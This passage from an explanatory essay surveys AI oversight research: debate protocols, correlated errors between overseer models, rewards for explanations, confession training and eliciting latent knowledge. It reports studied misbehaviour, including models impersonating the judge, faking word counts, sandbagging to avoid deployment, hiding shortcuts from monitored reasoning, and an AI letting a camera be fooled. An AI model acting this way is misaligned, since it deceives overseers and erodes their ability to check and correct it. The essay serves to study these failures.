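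Suppose the network-defence agent lets a theft through and its opponent is a copy of itself. The theft looks like an ordinary backup to the engineer. To win, the opponent has to give the engineer a reason to think otherwise, such as "the timing of these packets doesn't match any earlier backup from this server", which the engineer can check in the logs. Training therefore rewards the opponent for describing the timing pattern, and the engineer doesn't have to guess beforehand which details matter.

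The judge also doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program and an opponent that reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value. The AI that submitted the change traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library the company runs, which the judge can look up in a minute.

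In theory, debate lets a judge with little time settle extremely hard questions. The original proposal showed that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes an extension to problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. It relies on cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw that exists.

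Barnes and Christiano also distinguish between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning and knowing it by generalising from data. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. If the agent learned to react to the rhythm from ten million past uploads, the opponent can point to the rhythm, but the engineer will want to know why it suggests theft. The true answer may be that past uploads with that rhythm were usually thefts.

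### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions. At first, players defending wrong answers relied on evasion and ambiguity, and rule changes, including cross-examination, dealt with those tactics. But the researchers had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

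Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number whose prime factors nobody knows. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can therefore only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. A judge who samples a few steps of either argument will almost certainly find them correct. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, ten random checks will miss it 99% of the time.

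In this case the judge might learn that factoring is hard and that checking the other proof is much easier, so Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the example to defeat debate. The physics questions worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments. The dishonest player repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is one in 1,024, so the player has almost certainly assumed something false, but neither side knows what it is.

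Honest arguments can look just as bad. In one partial argument about icebergs, the honest side had listed more than twenty points and completed only one branch. An expert often reaches an answer quickly by using concepts that took years to acquire, and has to abandon those concepts when every step must make sense to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI, where the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

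Amplification has this problem too, because its tree of subquestions is also a long argument in which one bad answer can spoil the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find any single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. This may limit amplification to arguments that are small compared with the computation used to train the agent, and they thought many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that small.

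### Probabilities in place of objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues devised prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The *prover*, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The *estimator*, Bob, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue, and she earns a reward only if she can say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

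Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither of them knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to pick the false one, and he would fail nine times out of ten. Now he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

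Saying that 90% is too high also earns her nothing on average. An argument that confuses both players equally therefore doesn't pay.

In the full protocol, Alice splits the chosen subclaim again, Bob estimates the new pieces, and this continues through d levels until people can judge the remaining claim directly. At each level above the last, a random draw from Bob's new probabilities decides whether the pieces support the claim. Alice's reward at level k is

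r_k = a(v − p) / ρ^k.

Here p is the probability Bob assigned to the claim earlier. The number a is 1 if Alice says p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. The outcome v is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. At the last level, k is 0 and v comes from human judgement. Since k decreases and ρ is greater than 1, the stakes rise as the debate approaches that judgement. If Bob has misled everyone at earlier levels, an honest Alice can win back more than she has lost.

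Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and who limits her average payoff to

(the chance that Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. And if Alice is honest and her argument meets two conditions, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. Honest answers therefore earn her more than wrong ones, and developers can tell from her average payoff whether training has worked.

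One condition is that Alice can correctly answer every subquestion in her own argument. The other is *stability*, which means that if each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, suppose two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. A proof that fails if any of its 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100. The first published version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

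If an argument fails these conditions, Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may lose too. The protocol is then safe but unhelpful, like an overseer who refuses whatever nobody understands. Bob's computation also grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is only sure of earning 1/256. η must be smaller than that, which multiplies the computation by at least another 65,000. The theorem establishes only that a good Bob exists, so training would still have to find one.

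For the knowledge gap, the condition about subquestions is the hardest to meet. An agent fails it if it blocks uploads because of a rhythm but answers questions about rhythms and theft poorly. Prover-estimator debate can stop such an agent from winning with a bad argument, but it cannot supply the good argument the agent lacks.

### Debate in practice

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the usual method of training on an AI judge's scores. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed while the stronger model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to fool the judge, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, for instance by stating that the judge was convinced.

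With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The network's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a network trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the last two. This gain is small, but staying near peak accuracy matters more because nobody would know when to stop training in a task without an answer key.

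In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Against a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed errors that weren't there. Giving the other side a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

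In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles, without further training. Adding a critic raised the judge's score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. When it didn't help, the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if debate works by passing knowledge from the critic to the judge.

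People gain something from debate too, though they remain easy to mislead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer didn't help. Groups that took a weighted vote reached 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

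*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training debaters on judges' verdicts would also select for whatever sways the judges.

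In all these experiments, the questions had known answers and a debater could state the objections in a few sentences. The experiments measure how well knowledge reaches the judge once someone states it. Nobody yet knows how often a debater would manage to describe something like the packet rhythm.

### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies of one network are likely to share errors, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent reviewers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this to a plan in which AI agents do the research meant to show that the next generation of agents is safe. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one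 assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least one in ten. Shared weights, training data and training methods make such common assumptions more likely, and they can be hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate, amplification and similar methods have no satisfactory way to combine such correlated evidence.

Different models also make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are most similar among accurate models and among models that share a developer or a basic design.

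The natural remedy is to choose an overseer from another family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much this can achieve. Let p1 and p2 be the chances that each of two models accepts a false claim, and let c be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

p1p2 + c√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

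If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent. Two identical copies, whose errors have a correlation of 1, both accept the full 20%. The shared rate is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and between model families, respectively, when they used a simple classifier to read the internal numbers of 15 open models. The measured rate of shared mistakes was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With a second type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher between families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%), even though the correlation was lower. Choosing a more accurate overseer helped more than choosing one from a different family.

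Juries have brought similarly small gains. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models' errors correlate even with those of a different kind of AI judge.

Some shared mistakes are easy to detect without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the check misses models that consistently give the same wrong answer, which is how a well-trained overseer usually fails.

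An agent and its copies can share a blind spot without there being a knowledge gap between them. If new backup software misleads them all, the agent isn't using any knowledge that the overseer lacks. A copy can also catch another copy's errors when it has a reason to look for them, even though they share weights. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver and the critic were the same network, and the critic still kept the judge from being fooled.

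However, training can exploit a flaw in the overseer's scoring that none of the copies knows about. A participant in an online discussion of amplification imagined an agent whose reasoning on some unrelated subject triggers such a flaw. The agent reasons this way because earlier versions that did so got high scores. It isn't trying to deceive anyone, so its copies have no deception to report. Another participant suggested saving every version of the agent, having the overseer inspect the whole sequence, and retraining from just before the problem appeared. This should work if training changes the agent gradually, so that some earlier version can always supervise the next, but the first participant doubted that future training methods would be so gradual.

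### Christiano's view in 2020

In 2020, Christiano wrote that he doubted amplification or debate could be enough by themselves as AI systems grew more capable. He expected some of a model's knowledge never to appear in any amplified answer, so agents trained on those answers would never acquire it. A competitor that trained its agents directly would not have this disadvantage.

He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up. It deals with an agent's more obvious advantages over a person, such as speed, size and experience, which makes the remaining difficulties easier to see. He thought unstated knowledge was a problem for every approach, and he knew of none that had made theoretical progress on it. He saw a significant chance that the solution would need ideas that look nothing like amplification or debate, and that these would make most of the details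 of both obsolete.

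## Can the agent be rewarded for explaining itself?

If some of what the agent knows never appears in its answers, the overseer could try paying for it. Christiano suggested that the agent output an explanation z along with its action y, and that training maximise

B(x, y, z) + λ·Info(x, y, z).

B is the score the overseer gives the action after reading the explanation. Info measures how much the explanation told the overseer that the overseer could not have worked out alone. Developers choose λ, which sets how much an informative explanation counts compared with a good action. In the painting example, an agent that names the picture it copied gives the overseer very useful information, because the overseer can then compare the two pictures.

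### Why no λ works

Suppose the agent can paint an original picture, copy a painting and keep quiet about it, or copy a painting and name the source.

| What the agent does | B | Info | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paints an original picture | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copies and hides it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Copies and discloses it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 + λ |

The hidden copy scores 0.2 higher than the original work, whatever λ is, because a better painter made the picture it came from. The original work earns nothing for information because there is nothing to disclose. The agent scores highest by hiding the copy if λ is below 0.8 and by disclosing it if λ is above 0.8. A high λ therefore gives the agent a reason to copy so that it has something to disclose.

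The scheme can work if original work can also earn the reward for information. If the agent could submit its sketches with an original picture and earn 0.5 for information, its total would be 0.8 + 0.5λ, the highest of its options for any λ between 0.4 and 1.2. But an agent that copies could draw fake sketches afterwards. If the overseer can't tell them from real ones, hidden copying earns 1.0 + 0.5λ, which is again more than original work earns.

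### Separate rewards

Another option is to train the action and the explanation on separate objectives, which removes the need to choose λ. One part of the agent chooses the picture and is rewarded only with B. Another part writes the explanation and is rewarded only with Info, so it names the source whenever there is one. The first part then gets 0.2 for a copy and 0.8 for an original picture, and learns to paint originals.

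This assumes that the second part can expose whatever the first part does. If it misses a fraction q of copies, a copy earns on average

1.0q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8q,

which is more than 0.8 only if q is above 0.75. So it seems enough to expose slightly more than one copy in four. But training favours whatever kind of copying the explanations miss most often. If one kind escapes nine times in ten, it earns 0.92 on average, and the agent will tend to settle on it. The two objectives may also interfere with each other. If both parts share weights, an adjustment that makes the explanations vaguer can raise B, and training on B will favour it.

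Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* keeps the sum but changes what the overseer knows when it scores the action. The overseer scores each picture before reading its explanation, using everything it learned from earlier explanations, and rewards an explanation only for new information. The first time the agent copies in a particular way and explains it, it earns 1.0 + λ. The second time, the overseer recognises the trick, so the agent earns 0.2 for the copy and nothing for the explanation. Each picture is a separate episode, so the agent has no incentive to save an explanation for later. Eventually it should run out of tricks that increase its reward.

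Whether this works depends on how far each explanation generalises. "I copied this painting" exposes one source out of perhaps a million, and the agent can copy a different painting next time. In the oracle model, it could reveal a new secret string in every episode and never use up all 2^80 of them. A better explanation would help the overseer recognise a whole class of copies, for instance by pointing to a sign in the record of the agent's computation that appears whenever it copies. Saunders accepts that the method won't help with deceptions that the agent cannot explain in this general way. The method also makes explaining harder to learn, because it rewards the agent only once for each kind of explanation. An agent may be able to deceive the overseer for some time before it can explain how, and nothing would alert the overseer.

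The scheme also needs a way to measure Info. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders describes a small experiment in which this would be easy. An agent has to alter some data so that nobody can recover a sensitive fact from it, such as each person's income, but it also has a second objective of leaving the fact in a form that its own network can decode. The decoding network serves as the explanation. The overseer can test it directly by running it to see how much of the fact remains, which is rarely possible with explanations in words. The agent chooses how much random noise to add to the overseer's copy, and this choice measures its honesty. Saunders expected the agent to look for encodings that it could read and the overseer couldn't.

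### Rewarding variety

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* tries to do without explanations. It starts from the observation that many outputs may look equally good to the overseer, which leaves the agent free to pick a bad one. The proposed remedy is to reward the agent for varying its outputs. If d(y) is the probability that the agent produces y, a simple version of the objective is

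E[B(y)] + α·H(d), where H(d) = −Σ d(y) log₂ d(y).

H is the *entropy* of the agent's choices, measured in bits, and it is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose any output. The constant α sets how much variety counts toward the objective. This objective has a single best solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to 2^(B(y)/α), so outputs with equal scores are equally likely.

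In the oracle model, this favours the honest agent. An honest search can end at any of about 2^90 strings, which gives an entropy of 90 bits. The shortcut can produce at most 2^80 strings, which limits its entropy to 80 bits, so the honest agent earns an extra 10α.

Christiano's main objection was that nobody could measure the entropy during training. The obvious method is to train a second network to estimate how likely each output was. But that network can't tell honest strings from shortcut strings any better than the overseer can, so it would give both agents the same bonus. Counting repeated answers wouldn't help much either, because an agent using the shortcut could answer the same question about a trillion times before it was likely to repeat itself. The proposal's author suggested building outputs in reversible steps, which would let people calculate each output's probability, but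 conceded that this fails for functions that are easy to run and hard to reverse, such as the oracle.

Even a perfect measure of entropy would help only if bad outputs were rare. Christiano pointed out that a good plan may have to get every step right, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in its other steps. If one sound plan and 999 flawed ones get the same score, an agent rewarded for variety will submit a flawed one 99.9% of the time.

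### Penalties for what the overseer rarely catches

Improbable oversight, which pairs random checks for cheating with heavy penalties, rests on a principle that Saunders takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham: a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. If copying gains the agent 1 when it goes undetected, the overseer detects it 1% of the time, and the penalty is P, the agent expects

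0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P,

which is negative only if P is more than 99.

Large penalties also affect honest agents that can't rule out having done something wrong. Saunders imagines an agent that writes essays using a library too big for it to read in full, so it might repeat another author's work by accident. Suppose the penalty is 100, and an essay on any subject has a 5% chance of accidental overlap. Many books discuss Shakespeare, so a random check might catch an overlap there 20% of the time, making the expected penalty 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1. An overlap in an essay on an obscure blog post might match only one book, and a random check would catch it 1% of the time, making the expected penalty 0.05. The agent will write about the blog post even if people would much rather read about Shakespeare. It has learned to prefer work whose faults are hard for the overseer to find.

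The overseer could fix this by dividing the penalty by the chance of detection in each case. With a penalty of 5 for the Shakespeare essay and 100 for the other, the expected penalty would be 0.05 for both. But the overseer would need to know each chance of detection, which Saunders calls unrealistic. He suggests a deliberately low estimate instead, which would keep the deterrent but remove only some of the excess caution.

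He also considers letting the agent attach a report to its action. The overseer would then punish the agent only if some other explanation made the action look worse than the report did. An agent that disclosed everything would not be punished, and the overseer wouldn't have to reward it for having something to disclose.

### Confessions

OpenAI tested separate rewards on a large language model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model answers a request and then, when prompted, writes a second text called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for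 the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

This differs from the two-part scheme, in which disclosure lowered the reward for the action. In the painting example, a model trained like OpenAI's would still copy, because the hidden copy earns 1.0. It would then earn a second reward for admitting it. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. If developers used the confessions to lower the rewards for answers, the model would again gain by choosing misconduct that its confessions miss.

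In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. The wording suggests that this is a share of all answers. If so, the model failed to confess more than 4.4% of its misbehaviour. Most of these failures came from genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake.

One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge accepted more and more of these false counts. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

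Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because it is easy to tell the truth in a confession. A model might solve a hard programming task 10% of the time but pass 50% of the time with a program that merely tricks the tests, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, the model could lie again and get away with it half the time, or it could point to the line that tricks the tests, which a judge can easily check. If the judge confirms a true admission more than half the time, honesty earns more. This argument is convincing for deliberate cheating, since a model that cheated on purpose can usually show how.

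In follow-up tests with a somewhat improved version of the training, the model became much more likely to say that its bad behaviour had violated an instruction. An exception was *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly) in a test where the model read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. But an overseer deciding whether to trust the model would want to know why it gave wrong answers more than how many it gave.

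Confessions also have a fixed form, so they may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. The network-defence agent could truthfully report that it followed every instruction without mentioning the rhythm of the packets. A chain of thought is more likely to reveal something unexpected. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read the chain of thought did better than one that read the confession. But confessions worked even for models that wrote no chain of thought, so they may remain useful as models write down less of their reasoning.

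Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, so it could also change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is off while the main model answers. Developers can then make the reporter very suspicious or wordy without affecting the answers.

### Reports that go unrewarded, or get punished

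When training doesn't reward honest reports, whether a model gives them can depend largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned from examples to admit failed attempts, but the new training rewarded only correct solutions. The researchers repeated the training 20 times, and the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

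Tiny differences in training could greatly change how often a model admitted its failures. In one test, Feng and colleagues resumed training from the same half-trained model ten times, changing only the random choices it made from then on. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest range in eight such tests.

Admissions also depended on the layout of the text. In the main setup, the models admitted failures more often and more consistently when the researchers inserted the blank line that usually came before a report. Adding a message that the answer was wrong didn't make the admissions more consistent. So an overseer can't assume that a silent model failed to detect its error, or that telling it about the error will produce an admission. Feng and colleagues made reporting steadier by penalising their small models for drifting from their original behaviour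 on failed attempts, but the models then solved fewer puzzles.

Punishing what a model writes about its misconduct can be worse than ignoring it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

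If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. The accident reduced the reward for disclosed shortcuts but not for hidden ones, which is the opposite of what λ was supposed to do.

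### Explanations the overseer cannot check

Rewarding honesty works only if the judge can recognise an honest explanation. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true explanation and h the chance that it accepts an invented one. The agent earns more by telling the truth only if v is greater than h. In the letter with false word counts, v was high because even a poor counter can check one sentence when someone points to it.

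The engineer in the network example has a harder task, because he or she can use the logs to confirm the rhythm of the packets but not its connection to theft. The engineer might accept the true explanation 30% of the time and a false story about a suspicious foreign address 60% of the time. Training would then teach the agent to tell such stories. An agent that repeats what the engineer would have concluded anyway could do even better.

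Changing the definition of Info doesn't remove this difficulty. If the overseer rewards explanations that change its mind, a surprising false explanation can earn as much as an equally surprising true one. The overseer could instead reward explanations that improve its predictions, as in Saunders's experiment, but only for predictions whose outcomes it will eventually learn. Suppose the agent has changed the monitoring so that thefts leave no trace. Revealing this would improve the overseer's predictions of future alarms no more than falsely assuring it that the network is secure, since both imply that there will be no alarms.

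Developers can still hope that a model rewarded for honesty where people can check it will stay honest where they can't. OpenAI's results provide some support for this, since the tests included kinds of tasks that the confession training had not covered. But the researchers could score a confession only if they had another way to find out what the model had done. For example, a reader could have learned everything in the confession about the letter by counting the words.

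Barak and colleagues suggest a comparison that would help show whether a model's confessions convey more than a careful reader could find in its text. While confessing, a model can use the internal numbers it computed when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. Researchers could ask it to confess on behalf of a different model, whose text it can read but whose internal numbers it doesn't have. If it does just as well, its confessions probably rely on the text alone. If it is more accurate about its own answers, some of what it reports may come from knowledge that isn't in the text. As of January 2026, Barak and colleagues had not made this comparison.

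## Can an agent be trained to report what nobody can check?

A judge can check a confession that points to a line of cheating code, but nobody can check the network-defence agent's report that an upload was a theft if the agent's only evidence is a rhythm the engineer has no reason to trust. In 2020, Christiano called facts like the theft *inaccessible information*. His definition starts from two ways of getting a fact out of a trained model.

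People can train a model to report a fact by checking the fact themselves and rewarding correct answers. Or they can rely on *transfer*, which happens when the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check also correctly answers others. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might do so by simulating the world, and could then run the same simulation for a month. A fact is accessible if some combination of checking and transfer can get a model to report it, and otherwise inaccessible. The distinction isn't sharp, and Christiano didn't know whether long-range predictions would be accessible.

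He expected transfer to fail often. For example, people can check how senators vote but not the state of the alliances among them, and a bank statement may not show who really controls the account. He thought information that people can't check would become dangerous if people care about it, if those who can't use it lose out to those who can, and if some AI systems can use it to pursue long-term goals of their own. People also start at a disadvantage because they need access to one particular fact, whether a plan leaves them well off, while a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that training happens to produce. That goal might be a high total reward over 50 years, learned by transfer from rewards over 50 minutes.

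### Saying what the trainer will like

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the difficulty with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions accurately. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, so they train the network to add an explanation. Since they don't know the right explanation, they can only reward explanations that are short and plausible.

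The hope is to train a network that describes whatever regularity it uses. Christiano worried that training might instead produce what he called the *instrumental policy*, which gives whichever answer the trainers will score best. Given a question x, it outputs the answer y that minimizes L(x, y), where L is the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Asked why the planets move as they do, it gives the explanation its trainers will like best.

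This policy may be easier to learn than honesty. It needs only that substitution, while an honest reporter needs new machinery to turn the network's internal numbers into an explanation. A weak network would carry out the policy badly because it couldn't predict how the trainers would react, but a capable one would score at least as well as an honest network. Both would tell the truth when the trainers can check the answer, because the truth then scores best. The instrumental policy can also give a false answer that the trainers can't check and would rate more highly. For example, if they find it absurd that gravity acts across empty space, it can say that the planets ride on invisible spheres.

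One commenter doubted that the network would have found Newton's laws, since people could predict positions in the sky long before Newton. The network may well have found something else, but the trainers would have the same trouble getting an honest description of that.

The *Reply* attributes the problem to search. Machine learning sets up a test, tries a huge number of candidate programs and keeps one that scores well. Nobody designs an aeroplane or a pair of chopsticks this way. If a test can't distinguish an honest program from a plausible one, the remedy may be to design AI systems from principles that people understand. Christiano answered that search currently far outperforms design in AI. He had some hope that AI systems would eventually do the designing, but preferred to prepare for a future in which search still outperforms design. Another commenter raised the more basic difficulty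 that even if people understand every part of a learning program, once it has read a book it contains things that nobody put there by hand.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues made the problem more precise in their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many mechanical devices. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them.

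The core of this AI is the *predictor*, a network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence with the highest predicted rating. This works well if that sequence traps the robber. But a sequence that lets the robber put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera gets the same rating.

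The predictor must take the screen into account somehow to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. So Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it honestly answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. More cameras would help too, but a powerful AI that searches for plans whose videos people rate highly may find one that gets around every camera, and the owners would have to keep improving the cameras to stay ahead of it.

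The obvious way to train the reporter is to start with easy cases, where the AI operating the vault is weak enough that people can follow everything it does. The reporter learns to give the same answers as those people. Christiano and colleagues initially found it plausible that such a reporter would also answer honestly in harder cases, but they then described two different reporters that would do equally well in this training.

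*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables with links showing which depend on which. The people's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The *direct translator* searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

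| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber puts up a perfect screen and takes it | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like the top two rows, because nobody could label the bottom one correctly. Both reporters therefore get the same score, and gradient descent might find either. Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator, the unwanted reporter, a higher score. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator matches 980 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000.

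### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it fails. A single such world, even an unlikely one, defeats the proposal if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and in effect knows that the answer is wrong. They chose this strict standard because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

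The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the observers do. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

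The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. Its answers match every label the operator can supply, but it still fails when the AI uses a trick no person would think of, such as exploiting a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants could teach the operator about transistors, but explaining everything gradient descent has found might cost far more than the training did. The builder therefore turns to *imitative generalisation*, which lets a search procedure do the learning while people do the predicting. It looks for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. If z is the change, written as a set of notes, the procedure looks for the z that maximises

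Σ log P_H(v_i | x_i, z),

where x_i is the start of a video together with the actions, v_i is what the camera showed next, and P_H is the probability that people who accept the notes would give it. A trained model stands in for the people, since nobody could read millions of drafts. Suppose one note says that the camera repeats its last image whenever the heater and the lights come on together. If people with this note give the right continuation a 90% chance instead of 10%, the score for that video rises by log 9, and they now know about a trick that would have fooled them.

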